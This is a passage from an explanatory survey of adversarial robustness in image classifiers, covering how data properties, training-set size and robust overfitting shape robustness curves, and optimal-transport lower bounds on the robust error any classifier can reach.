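Networks trained on data with sharper labels tended to have a larger rise in loss under FGSM. Across the six networks, the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.77 at 1/255 and between 0.18 and 0.58 at 8/255, so label sharpness predicts the start of the curve better than the rest. This result may not carry over to PGD curves, because the networks were ordinarily trained, the attack took only one step, and the results measure loss rather than error. Medical and ordinary images also differ in many other ways, any of which could produce the correlation. Konz and Mazurowski warn that other factors may be at work.

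### Resolution and complexity

Distance is only one of the data properties that may affect robustness. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of 77 papers, groups these properties under eight headings, including the number of input values, the density of each class and the quality of the labels.

The number of input values is a likely cause, since a linear classifier with many weak features gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to shift. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) tests this with whole curves, using MNIST digits enlarged from 28 × 28 pixels to 56 × 56 and 112 × 112. The enlargement replaces each pixel with a block of identical ones, which adds input values but no information.

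With ordinary training, networks were much easier to attack under ℓ2 on the larger versions of the images. With PGD adversarial training, the curve became twice as wide each time the side length doubled. This would be expected if resolution made no real difference, because copying each pixel of a perturbation into a 2 × 2 block doubles the perturbation's ℓ2 length. The ordinary networks were therefore more vulnerable on larger images because of how they were trained, not because of the data.

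Each 56 × 56 MNIST digit has 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and both data sets have ten classes. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were still far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that CIFAR-10 is more complex. Neighbouring pixels in MNIST are very similar and the digits of one class vary little, while photographs of one class are spread over a much larger part of the input space. This is plausible, but the experiment compares only two data sets, which differ in more than complexity.

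Resolution affects real photographs differently from enlarged digits. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and found that attacks on the larger versions needed less distortion to reach the same success rate. This is compatible with the result for enlarged digits, because a sharper photograph contains fine detail that a network can learn to use and an attacker can alter, while copying pixels to enlarge a digit adds no such detail. The trend may not hold for very small images. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), robustness on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 generally fell as input size grew, but under most attacks it was also worse at the smallest sizes.

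### Training and test data changed together

Ding and colleagues trained and tested their networks on altered images, so their results can't show whether saturated training images produce a better classifier or saturated test images are easier to defend. Separating these effects requires training one network on original images and another on saturated images, then measuring the robust accuracy of each on both kinds of test images. For saturation level 16, we have values for only two of these four combinations.

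| | Test on original images | Test on saturated images |
|---|---|---|
| Train on original images | 43.2% | – |
| Train on saturated images | – | 79.4% |

Comparing cells down a column shows the effect of changing the training data while keeping the test set fixed, and comparing cells along a row shows the effect of changing the test data while keeping the model fixed. Without the missing cells, nobody can tell how much of the 36-point difference comes from each effect, or whether saturation helps only when it is present in both the training and test data.

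A network trained only on ordinary photographs may misclassify strongly saturated ones even without an attack, so each missing cell needs a clean accuracy as well as an attack success rate. A milder change, such as saturation at level 3 or a small gamma correction, would make the four cells easier to compare. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) provides one such cell for a different alteration, training on altered CIFAR-10 images and testing on the original test set.

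Even four cells would leave another difference, because a change of 8/255 made before saturation is not equivalent to one made after it. One remedy is to build the saturation into the network as its first layer, train the rest on saturated images, and let the attacker change the original photograph, so that the budget applies to the same pixels for every model. At saturation level 16, changing a pixel value from 127 to 128 would move the input to the next layer from 0.25 to 0.75, so most of the advantage from saturation would probably disappear.

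### Whole curves on more than one data set

Ding and colleagues mostly measured one budget per data set, 0.3 for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST versions and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so their results don't show the shape of each curve. A network trained on saturated images might stay near 79% well past 8/255, as a rounding classifier would, or drop sharply just beyond its training budget.

Risse and colleagues plotted whole curves for four data sets, using a penalty on small margins together with adversarial training. The MNIST network was very robust and the traffic-sign network was not, as the distances would suggest. The curves for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST did not match what the researchers expected from the distances. But the training budget was 0.1 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 4/255 for the traffic signs and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The Fashion-MNIST network trained against perturbations nearly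 13 times as large as the CIFAR-10 network did, which could account for much of the gap between their curves.

Recent work has not filled this gap for altered data sets. Scionis and colleagues used different models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so their curves can't isolate the effect of the data. *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026) adapts the same pretrained networks to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, MNIST and SVHN. Accuracy for one of them, DenseNet, ranged from 4.79% to 78.24%, but that range reflects differences between three attacks, one of them random noise, as well as between data sets.

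The cleanest recent comparison is by Liu and colleagues, who used the same architecture and training budget for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust error under PGD was 28 points higher on CIFAR-100 at an attack budget of 4/255, 21 points higher at 8/255 and about equal at 24/255.

A higher clean error on CIFAR-100 would explain some of the difference at small budgets, but the curves also have different shapes. Of the images that each network still classified correctly under PGD at 4/255, it misclassified 37% on CIFAR-10 and 44% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. Of those still classified correctly at 12/255, it misclassified 63% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on CIFAR-100 at 16/255. The CIFAR-100 network therefore has more images with small margins, but the few it still classifies correctly at large budgets are harder to attack than those in CIFAR-10.

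## How low could the curve be for any classifier on a given data set?

Once the budget reaches half the distance between two images of different classes, an attacker can replace either one with their midpoint. A classifier can give the midpoint only one label, so every classifier can be made to misclassify at least one of the two images. This holds for any architecture and training method, even if the classifier has memorised both images.

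Perfect robustness becomes impossible once the budget reaches half the smallest distance between classes. From the ℓ∞ distances that Risse and colleagues measured, this threshold is 0.135 (about 34/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.035 (about 9/255) for German traffic signs. Risse and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 threshold at about 0.25 because they considered turning one image all the way into the other. Yang and colleagues found a closer pair in the full CIFAR-10 training set, which lowers the threshold to 0.106 (27/255).

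A single conflicting pair forces only one error, which is 0.01% of 10,000 images. Finding the lowest possible curve at larger budgets requires counting the conflicting pairs without using any image twice.

### Counting conflicts with a matching

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) gives a four-step method for calculating the exact minimum for two classes at a given budget ε.

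1. Measure the distance from every example of one class to every example of the other.
2. Link each pair whose distance is at most 2ε.
3. Find the largest matching, meaning the largest set of links in which no example appears twice.
4. Divide the number of links in the matching by the total number of examples.

The result is the lowest robust error any classifier can have on these examples. Each link in the matching forces at least one error, and no two links share an example, so these errors fall on different examples.

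Some classifier also reaches this minimum. By König's theorem in graph theory, the largest matching has as many links as there are examples in the smallest set that touches every link. A classifier can accept errors on the examples in that set. No links remain between the other examples, so the attacker can't bring two of them from opposite classes to the same point, and the classifier can correctly label everything within ε of each one.

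Suppose class A consists of the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and class B consists of the points 3, 5 and 9.

| ε | Linked pairs | Largest matching | Minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3, 2–3 | 1 link | 1/6 |
| 1.5 | 0–3, 1–3, 2–3, 2–5 | 2 links (1–3, 2–5) | 2/6 |
| 3.5 | all except 0–9 and 1–9 | 3 links (0–3, 1–5, 2–9) | 3/6 |

The minimum is zero below ε = 0.5. It rises to 1/6 at 0.5, where perturbations can first move the points 2 and 3 to the same position, and stays at 1/6 until 1.5. At 3.5 it reaches 3/6, which a classifier could achieve by giving every point the same label.

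No single classifier achieves this whole curve. To classify the point 2 correctly under every attack with a budget of 1, a classifier has to assign everything up to 3 to class A, so it gets the point 3 wrong even without an attack. A boundary at 2.5 avoids that error, but then the attacker succeeds on both 2 and 3 at a budget of 1. The minimum is the best result at each budget separately, so even an ideal model's curve may have to lie above it at some budgets.

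Bhagoji and colleagues derived the method from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. Suppose two classes are equally common, and each example in one is paired with an example in the other. If C is the smallest possible fraction of pairs more than 2ε apart, the minimum error is (1 − C)/2. At ε = 1 in the example, at most one of the three pairs can be within 2ε, so C = 2/3 and the minimum error is 1/6. This version also works for continuous distributions, which have no finite list of examples to link.

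### The best classifier for Gaussian classes

For two Gaussian classes, Bhagoji and colleagues found the exact minimum over all classifiers. Suppose the classes are equally common and have means **μ** and −**μ**, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in every feature. An attacker can shift every input of the first class by −z and every input of the second by +z, where z is some perturbation within the budget. The means are then **μ** − z and −(**μ** − z), and no classifier can separate the shifted classes with an error below Φ(−‖**μ** − z‖₂). The attacker chooses the z that brings the means closest together. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that a linear classifier can hold the error to exactly that level, so neither side can do better:

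R\*(ε) = Φ( −min ‖**μ** − z‖₂ ), over all z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε

Under ℓ∞, the best z reduces the size of each feature's mean by ε, or to zero if the mean is smaller than ε. The formula becomes

R\*(ε) = Φ( −√( Σᵢ max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0)² ) )

The attack erases every feature whose mean is smaller than ε. The best weights are proportional to what remains of each mean, so they change with the budget, as in the earlier linear example. By the theorem, no non-linear classifier can do better than these weights. Near ε = 0.054, where the curves of the two Gaussian classifiers cross, a third choice of weights beats both. At ε = 0.05, weights of 1.95 for the strong feature and 0.05 for each weak one give an error of 2.2%, compared with 2.5% and 2.6% for the two classifiers. From ε = 0.1 upwards, no classifier can beat the one that uses only the strong feature.

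The best classifier changes with the budget because the attack's norm doesn't match the shape of the noise. Under ℓ2, the best z points along **μ**, and the minimum error is Φ(ε − ‖**μ**‖₂) for budgets up to ‖**μ**‖₂. The same classifier is best at all of these budgets, so robustness doesn't require giving up any clean accuracy.

### The gap to trained networks

Bhagoji and colleagues also applied the matching method to real images. They took classes 3 and 7 from three data sets: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They calculated the minimum error under ℓ2 for 2,000 training images of each class, then compared it with the error of PGD-trained networks under a PGD attack on the same data.

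The networks did worse than the minimum on all three data sets. The gap grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging altogether beyond budgets of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Yet the minimum error on CIFAR-10 reaches 50% only at a much larger budget than on the other two, so the failure there came long before the task became impossible. (CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many values, which by itself makes ℓ2 distances larger.)

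The comparison uses training data, so a failure to generalise to new images cannot explain the gap. Either the networks could not represent a good enough boundary, or training did not find one. The true gap may be larger, since PGD can miss errors.

Under ℓ∞, the minimum is much less informative. For the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pairs, it stays at almost zero until ε = 0.5, where it jumps to 50% because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey. For cats and horses, it rises above zero only after ε = 0.2, more than six times the usual budget of 8/255. Trained models are far above this minimum. Bartoldson and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network misclassified 26% of test images at 8/255.

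### More than two classes

With three or more classes, a matching no longer gives the exact answer, because several examples may conflict at one point. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) solved this case with a linear program, an optimisation whose objective and constraints are all linear.

The program gives each example v a number q_v, the probability that the classifier, which may choose labels at random, still labels it correctly after the worst perturbation. If the attacker can move several examples of different classes to the same point, their values of q_v can add up to at most 1, because the classifier's label probabilities at that point add up to 1. Dai and colleagues collect all such groups in a "conflict hypergraph", a graph whose links can join more than two examples. The program then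 maximizes the average q_v within these limits, and the minimum error is one minus that average.

If three examples of different classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets any two of them meet at the midpoint of a side, but no point is within reach of all three. A classifier that guesses between the two possible classes at each midpoint is right half the time on every example, so the minimum error is 1/2. A classifier that doesn't answer at random can be right about only one of the three, so its error is at least 2/3. At a budget of about 0.577, all three examples can reach the centre, and randomness no longer helps. Under ℓ∞, there is no budget at which every two examples can meet but all three can't, because the permitted regions are boxes with parallel sides. If every two such boxes overlap, they all share a point.

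Listing the groups takes a lot of computation. For the CIFAR-10 training set at ε = 4, the calculation took about three minutes with pairs alone and nearly three hours with groups of three, and had not finished after a day with groups of four. Leaving out the larger groups removes constraints, which can only lower the result, so it is still a valid lower bound. Leaving them out also seems to make little difference at small budgets. Adding 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four did not change the result at ε = 3.

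Most CIFAR-10 images have no conflicts at such budgets. The average ℓ2 distance to the nearest image of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks, so a typical image first conflicts with another at a budget of 4 or 5. For MNIST digits, the averages range from 4.3 to 7.1.

Dai and colleagues found a larger gap between the minimum possible error and the error of trained networks than earlier work had found for two classes. They trained a wide network on 1,000 planes, 1,000 birds and 1,000 ships from CIFAR-10, using TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. At a budget where the minimum error is close to zero, the network's error was about 60%, hardly better than the 67% from guessing. Larger networks helped only at ε = 1, the smallest budget in that comparison. At ε = 3, leaving out the training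 images that even the best classifier can't get right raised the error from 57% to 64%.

These budgets are at least twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the experiments mainly concern the right-hand part of the curve. Dai and colleagues also cite certified models, the best of which had an error of 60% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 44% on MNIST at ε = 2. They give the minimum possible error as 0 in both cases. For MNIST this is slightly too low, since their calculation for three of the digits gives 0.45% at ε = 2. The certified errors are upper bounds, so the true gap between these models' errors and the minimum may be smaller.

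### Bounds for other losses

Networks usually train on cross-entropy, which also depends on how much probability the network gives to wrong answers. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the calculation to cross-entropy and several other losses. The minimum error rate is a lower bound on the cross-entropy, because 1 − q is never more than −log q, but it is usually far too low. For cross-entropy with a fixed budget, the constraints on the probabilities stay the same and the program maximises the average of log q_v instead of q_v.

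The best classifier treats conflicts differently under cross-entropy than when it minimises errors. At ε = 1 in the example on the line, the point 3 conflicts with both 1 and 2. To minimise errors, the classifier gives the point 3 a probability of zero. Under cross-entropy, that would make the loss infinite, so the best classifier gives the point 3 a probability of 1/3 and the points 1 and 2 a probability of 2/3 each. The average cross-entropy is then 0.318, nearly twice the bound of 0.167 from the error rate.

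García Trillos and García Trillos calculated curves for 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Under ℓ∞ the minimum loss rises in steps, because the distances between digits cluster around a few values. Their solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ budgets. A robustness curve measures errors, so the original bound is still the right comparison for it. The cross-entropy bound is more useful for judging whether adversarial training has nearly reached the lowest possible loss on its training set.

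### From a sample to all images

All these minimums for real images apply to a particular sample. The best classifier for a sample only has to be right within ε of the examples in it, so the minimum for the whole population of possible images is generally higher.

The minimum error on a sample is, on average, lower than the minimum error on the population, because every sample has its own best classifier. The classifier that is best for the population has, on average, the same error on a random sample as on the population, and the best classifier for that sample does at least as well. The sample minimum tends to rise as the sample grows.

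Dai and colleagues give figures for the size of this effect on the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7, each of which has about 6,000 images in the full training set.

| ε (ℓ2) | Full training set | 1,000 training images per digit | Test set (1,000 per digit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45% | 0.20% | 0.25% |
| 2.5 | 2.60% | 1.93% | 1.49% |
| 3 | 10.98% | 8.77% | 7.73% |
| 3.5 | 25.87% | 22.83% | 21.81% |
| 4 | – | 40.83% | 39.87% |

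The two samples of equal size agree to within about one percentage point, but the full training set gives a higher minimum at every budget with a result. At ε = 2, the minimum from the full set is more than double the figure from 1,000 images per digit. At ε = 3.5, using the full set raises the minimum by only 3 points, from 22.8%, so the sample minimum is a better guide where conflicts are common. The table does not show where the figures would settle with more data.

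A high minimum on a large sample limits how well any classifier can do, but a minimum of zero may only mean that the sample is too small to contain images that conflict.

### Are common data sets separated well enough?

Yang and colleagues argue that accurate and robust classifiers exist for common image data sets, and that adversarial training loses accuracy because of faults in current methods. Their evidence is that the classes are more than twice the usual ℓ∞ budget apart in all four data sets they measured, once a few duplicates and badly labelled images are removed. This is also true between test and training images of different classes, and the smallest such distance for CIFAR-10 is 0.220.

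They then proved that such separation is enough. If any two possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can choose the class of the nearest possible input. After a perturbation smaller than r, an input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier's answer stays correct.

The proof requires separation between all possible inputs, but the measurements cover only the images in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that conflicting images must at least be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. They add that if the data sets are representative of the population, a robust classifier exists for the population too.

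Their control experiment shows how weak the evidence from separation is. When they gave the images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.231 for MNIST, still more than twice the usual budgets of 0.031 and 0.1. A perfectly robust classifier therefore exists even for the randomly labelled training images, although nobody could predict the random label of a new image.

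The ambiguous attacked images that Bartoldson and colleagues found are also a sign that the population minimum for CIFAR-10 is above zero at 8/255. If real photographs of two classes can both lie within 8/255 of such an image, no classifier can be right about both under attack, because it gives the image only one label.

Yang and colleagues also trained networks with the test images included in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network had 100.00% accuracy on clean test images and 99.99% under PGD at 0.031. They call access to the test data an unfair advantage and use the result only to show that standard networks can represent such a classifier. The result supports this at least for the attack they used, so limited capacity is unlikely to explain the usual results at this budget.

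When a network is trained without the test images, most of the shortfall at 8/255 comes from poor generalisation. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 93.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD on its training images but only 43.5% on test images. In the ℓ2 experiments at larger budgets, the networks could not fit their training images. The main cause of the gap between a trained model's curve and the minimum therefore seems to depend on the budget.

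Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, raised the accuracy of one TRADES network on PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 test images from 48.6% to 52.3%. It left the accuracy of the network with ordinary adversarial training almost unchanged, at 43.1%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the main difficulty and stresses the amount of training data.

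## How do the size and source of the training set change the curve on a fixed test set?

A network can gain some robustness from ordinary training if its training images are modified. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trained a network on a modified version of CIFAR-10, without adversarial examples, and tested it on the original test images.

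Their idea is based on features, where a feature is any number that a classifier computes from an image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true class, and robust if it still does so after the worst perturbation within the budget. In the Gaussian examples above, the weak features are useful, but they stop being robust once the budget exceeds their mean. Ordinary training relies on useful features whether or not they are robust, because both kinds lower the loss. If only robust features predicted the labels in the training set, ordinary training should produce a robust network.

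Ilyas and colleagues built such a training set with the help of a robust network:

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its second-to-last layer turns an image x into a list of numbers, g(x), from which the last layer computes the logits.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Alter the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps, to bring its list of numbers close to g(x).
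4. Give the altered image the label of x.

Because the starting image is random, any features in it that the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the new label. Ilyas and colleagues also made a version that starts from random noise and a control version that uses an ordinary network in step 1. The table shows accuracy on the original test images under PGD.

| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 (ℓ2) | ε = 0.5 (ℓ2) |
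|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, the same but starting from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Training a network on images built from other images gave more than half the benefit of adversarial training at a budget of 0.25, but less than a third at 0.5. At 0.25, the attack turned 44% of this network's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 9% for the adversarially trained network. At 0.5, the figures were 74% and 22%.

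Part of the shortfall comes from the mismatch between modified training images and ordinary test images. At a budget of 0.25, the network had 77.33% accuracy on the modified images it was trained on, 62.49% on modified versions of the test images and 48.27% on the ordinary test images. It therefore lost about 15 points by failing to generalise to new modified images, and about 14 more from the change to ordinary images.

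In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. They perturbed each training image slightly, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2, so that an ordinary network put it in a randomly chosen class, then labeled it with that class. The labels look random to a person, but a network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of the original test images correctly. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help to identify real images.

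*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples, which it calls "adversarial bugs", exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than features of the data. Removing non-robust features from the training set wouldn't necessarily prevent these.

### Does this robustness survive a stronger attack?

Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, retested the modified data set that Ilyas and colleagues published. They trained four kinds of network on it and attacked them with PGD and AutoAttack at budgets of 64/255 and 128/255 (about 0.25 and 0.5).

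| Network | No attack | PGD, 128/255 (ℓ2) | AutoAttack, 64/255 (ℓ2) | AutoAttack, 128/255 (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 65.25% | 63.73% | 10.42% | 0.47% |
| AlexNet | 57.07% | 26.58% | 8.11% | 0.62% |
| VGG11 | 68.41% | 47.49% | 26.33% | 6.94% |
| ResNet20 | 72.36% | 35.71% | 7.21% | 0.19% |

PGD changes few of the small network's correct predictions, but AutoAttack changes nearly all of them at the same budget. Among AutoAttack's component attacks under ℓ∞ at 8/255, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left the network with 60.02% accuracy, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss left it with 0% and Square Attack with 0.07%. PGD and the cross-entropy version of APGD were weaker because the network had become so confident about the images it classified correctly that the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanished.

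This is gradient masking, but nobody had added anything to the network to cause it. Tsilivis and colleagues got the same result when they optimised the training images directly for robustness. At 8/255, the small network trained on those images had 67.03% accuracy under PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack. With adversarial training, the same network had 31.49% under PGD and 26.18% under AutoAttack.

Their conclusion that the original claim of robustness from ordinary training was wrong goes too far, because their training differed from the original in ways that probably encouraged gradient masking. They used no data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images), trained for as many as 2,000 passes through the data, and chose the learning rate that gave the best accuracy under PGD, which favours networks that mask their gradients.

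*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested the effect of augmentation by training a ResNet-18 on a similar modified data set and attacking the model with AutoAttack.

| Augmentation | No attack | ε = 0.5 (ℓ2) | ε = 4/255 (ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
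| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

With flips and crops, accuracy at a budget of 0.5 was 19.49%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured under PGD for a network trained on an augmented set. They also tried an attack loss that compares logits directly, which should avoid the vanishing gradient, and it did no better than PGD at 0.25. Their result therefore looks roughly right for the network they trained. It is a modest result, though, because the network misclassifies about four in five test images at 0.5.

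The same paper tested three self-supervised methods. In these methods, a network first learns from unlabeled images, for example by filling in hidden parts, and only a final linear layer learns the classes. None of the three gained much robustness from the modified images. The choice of training images can therefore raise the curve a little, but how much depends on the training method.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

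In some problems, a classifier can reach high accuracy with a handful of training examples but needs far more to be robust. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two Gaussian classes with opposite means in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*.

Suppose there are 10,000 features. Each has a mean of +1 or −1 in the first class and the opposite mean in the second, with noise of standard deviation 5. The learner doesn't know which means are positive. It takes n labelled examples, reverses the sign of those from the second class, and uses each feature's average as that feature's weight. Putting typical values of these weights into the earlier formula for robust error under ℓ∞ gives the following curves.

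| Training examples | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 1% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 92% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The three classifiers are almost equally accurate without an attack, but every tenfold increase in training examples moves the steep part of the curve to the right. With one example, the noise in each weight is five times as large as the correct weight. This noise mostly cancels out over the 10,000 features when the classifier scores a new input. But it also makes the sum of the absolute weights about four times as large as it would be with the correct weights, which increases the attacker's effect on the score by the same factor.

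Schmidt and colleagues' theorem covers a whole range of such problems. If the mean vector has length √d, where d is the number of features, and the noise is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for an error of 1%. For a robust error of 1% at budget ε, a sufficient number of examples is

n ≈ c · ε² · √d

where c is a constant. This holds for budgets between ¼ · d^(−1/4) and ¼, while below that range one example is still enough. Doubling the budget therefore requires about four times as many examples.

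No learning method can avoid this requirement. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, again up to a constant, any method has an expected robust error of nearly 50%. In the proof, the attacker has the same examples as the learner and uses them to compute the best estimate of the mean vector. The attacker then subtracts this estimate from every input of the first class and adds it to every input of the second, so that the two classes look the same to anyone who knows only the examples. The attack is possible if no entry of the estimate exceeds ε in size, and a few examples move the best estimate only slightly away from zero.

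The theorem depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are +1 or −1, with each value only slightly more likely to match its class than not. A linear classifier again needs many examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to +1 or −1 needs just one example, for any budget below 1, because rounding removes the perturbation. They built a similar thresholding step into networks for MNIST, and these networks needed far fewer training images to become robust, but the step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

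### Smaller and larger training sets

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The subsets had the same proportion of each class, and each larger subset contained the smaller ones. They tested every network with 20-step PGD at several budgets. On all three data sets, reaching a given accuracy required many more training images under attack than without one. The difference is clearest on SVHN because it has more than 600,000 training images. There, accuracy without an attack stopped improving well before accuracy under attack did.

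For each training set size and test budget, the published charts plot the best result over several training budgets and, on SVHN, two network sizes. The points on one curve may therefore come from different networks. The largest training budget gave the best robust accuracy at almost every test budget.

Ding and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 1,000, 3,000, 9,000 and 27,000 training images and with the full training sets, but again with only one budget per data set (0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10). Robust accuracy on test images levelled off at 27,000 training images on MNIST but was still rising with the full set of 50,000 on CIFAR-10. At these budgets, more data might therefore raise the CIFAR-10 curve but would probably make little difference on MNIST.

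On most versions of the data, robust accuracy on the training images fell as the training set grew. A network can fit 1,000 images and the perturbations around them with a boundary that suits only those images. A larger set rules out more of these boundaries, so the training images become harder to fit and the learned boundary works better on new images.

### Can more data make a robust model worse?

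*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) proves that more training data can make simple adversarially trained models perform worse on unperturbed inputs when the perturbation budget used in training is large.

Their main model again uses Gaussian classes, and the loss is the negative of the score for the true class. Each weight must stay within a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Adversarial training then gives a feature full weight if the absolute value of its average over the training examples is greater than ε, and zero weight otherwise.

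Suppose a single feature has a mean of 1 and noise of standard deviation 2, and the training budget is 1.5. With few examples, its average over the training set often exceeds 1.5 by chance, so the classifier uses the feature. As the number of examples grows, the average settles near 1 and the classifier ignores the feature. Going from 4 examples to 100 raises the expected loss on clean inputs from −0.302 to −0.006.

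The expected loss under attack at a budget of 1.5, however, falls from 0.170 to 0.003. An attacker with that budget can reverse the feature, so the model does better by ignoring it. In this example, more data makes the model worse at a budget of zero and better at the training budget, much as a larger training budget does, so the example isn't evidence that more data harms robustness.

When the budget is well below the feature's mean, more data always lowers the clean loss. Min and colleagues also describe a middle range of budgets, just below the mean, where the clean loss falls, rises and then falls again. This doesn't seem to follow from their definitions. If ε is below the mean, each added example makes the average more likely to exceed ε and less likely to fall below −ε, so the expected clean loss should only fall.

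### Robust overfitting

The gap between training and test images that Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 appears mainly under attack. Schmidt and colleagues' wide network fitted the training set completely even under attack, but its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one.

This gap can widen during training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust error on test images reaches a minimum and then rises, while the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. The minimum usually comes soon after the first reduction in the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The table compares the lowest robust error under PGD with the error at the end of training.

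| Data set | ℓ∞ budget | Lowest | End | ℓ2 budget | Lowest | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this also affects networks trained on PGD attacks, and they lose robustness gradually, mostly on images they haven't seen.

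The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the point in training where it did best. It can matter as much as changing the training method. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, clearly better than earlier results with ordinary adversarial training, but that network was saved before the end of training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%, while ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 43.2%. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which makes the lowest errors slightly optimistic. A separate validation set avoids this.

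Early stopping also matters when comparing training sets of different sizes. A small set is easier to memorise, so training every network to the end could exaggerate the benefit of more data. Ding and colleagues partly guarded against this with a stronger penalty on large weights. Rice and colleagues tested only one budget for each norm and data set, so their results don't show whether early stopping raises the whole curve or mainly the part near the training budget.

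### Unlabelled and generated images

Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies for overfitting, including penalties on the weights, blanking out part of each image and blending pairs of images. None was clearly better than early stopping except semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images to the training set. At some points in training it gave a more robust network than early stopping alone, but the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

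Unlabelled images can help because a classifier can often label clean images accurately even if it isn't robust to attack. A common approach is to train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, use it to label the rest, and use both sets for adversarial training. In the Gaussian example, a classifier trained on one labelled example makes almost no mistakes without an attack. It could label 99 more inputs nearly perfectly, and averaging all 100 would give almost the same curve as 100 labelled examples. At ε = 0.25, robust error would fall from 53% to under 0.1% with no more human labels.

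With photographs, the first classifier makes more mistakes, and the extra images may differ from the test images. Rice and colleagues cite three papers from 2019, including one by Carmon and colleagues, in which unlabelled data nevertheless improved robust generalisation.

Images from a generative model can enlarge the training set in the same way. Bartoldson and colleagues used generated images resembling CIFAR-10 for their scaling experiments. Their best network reached 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 17 points higher than Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network reached under PGD. But the two networks also differ in size and training method, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of the data.

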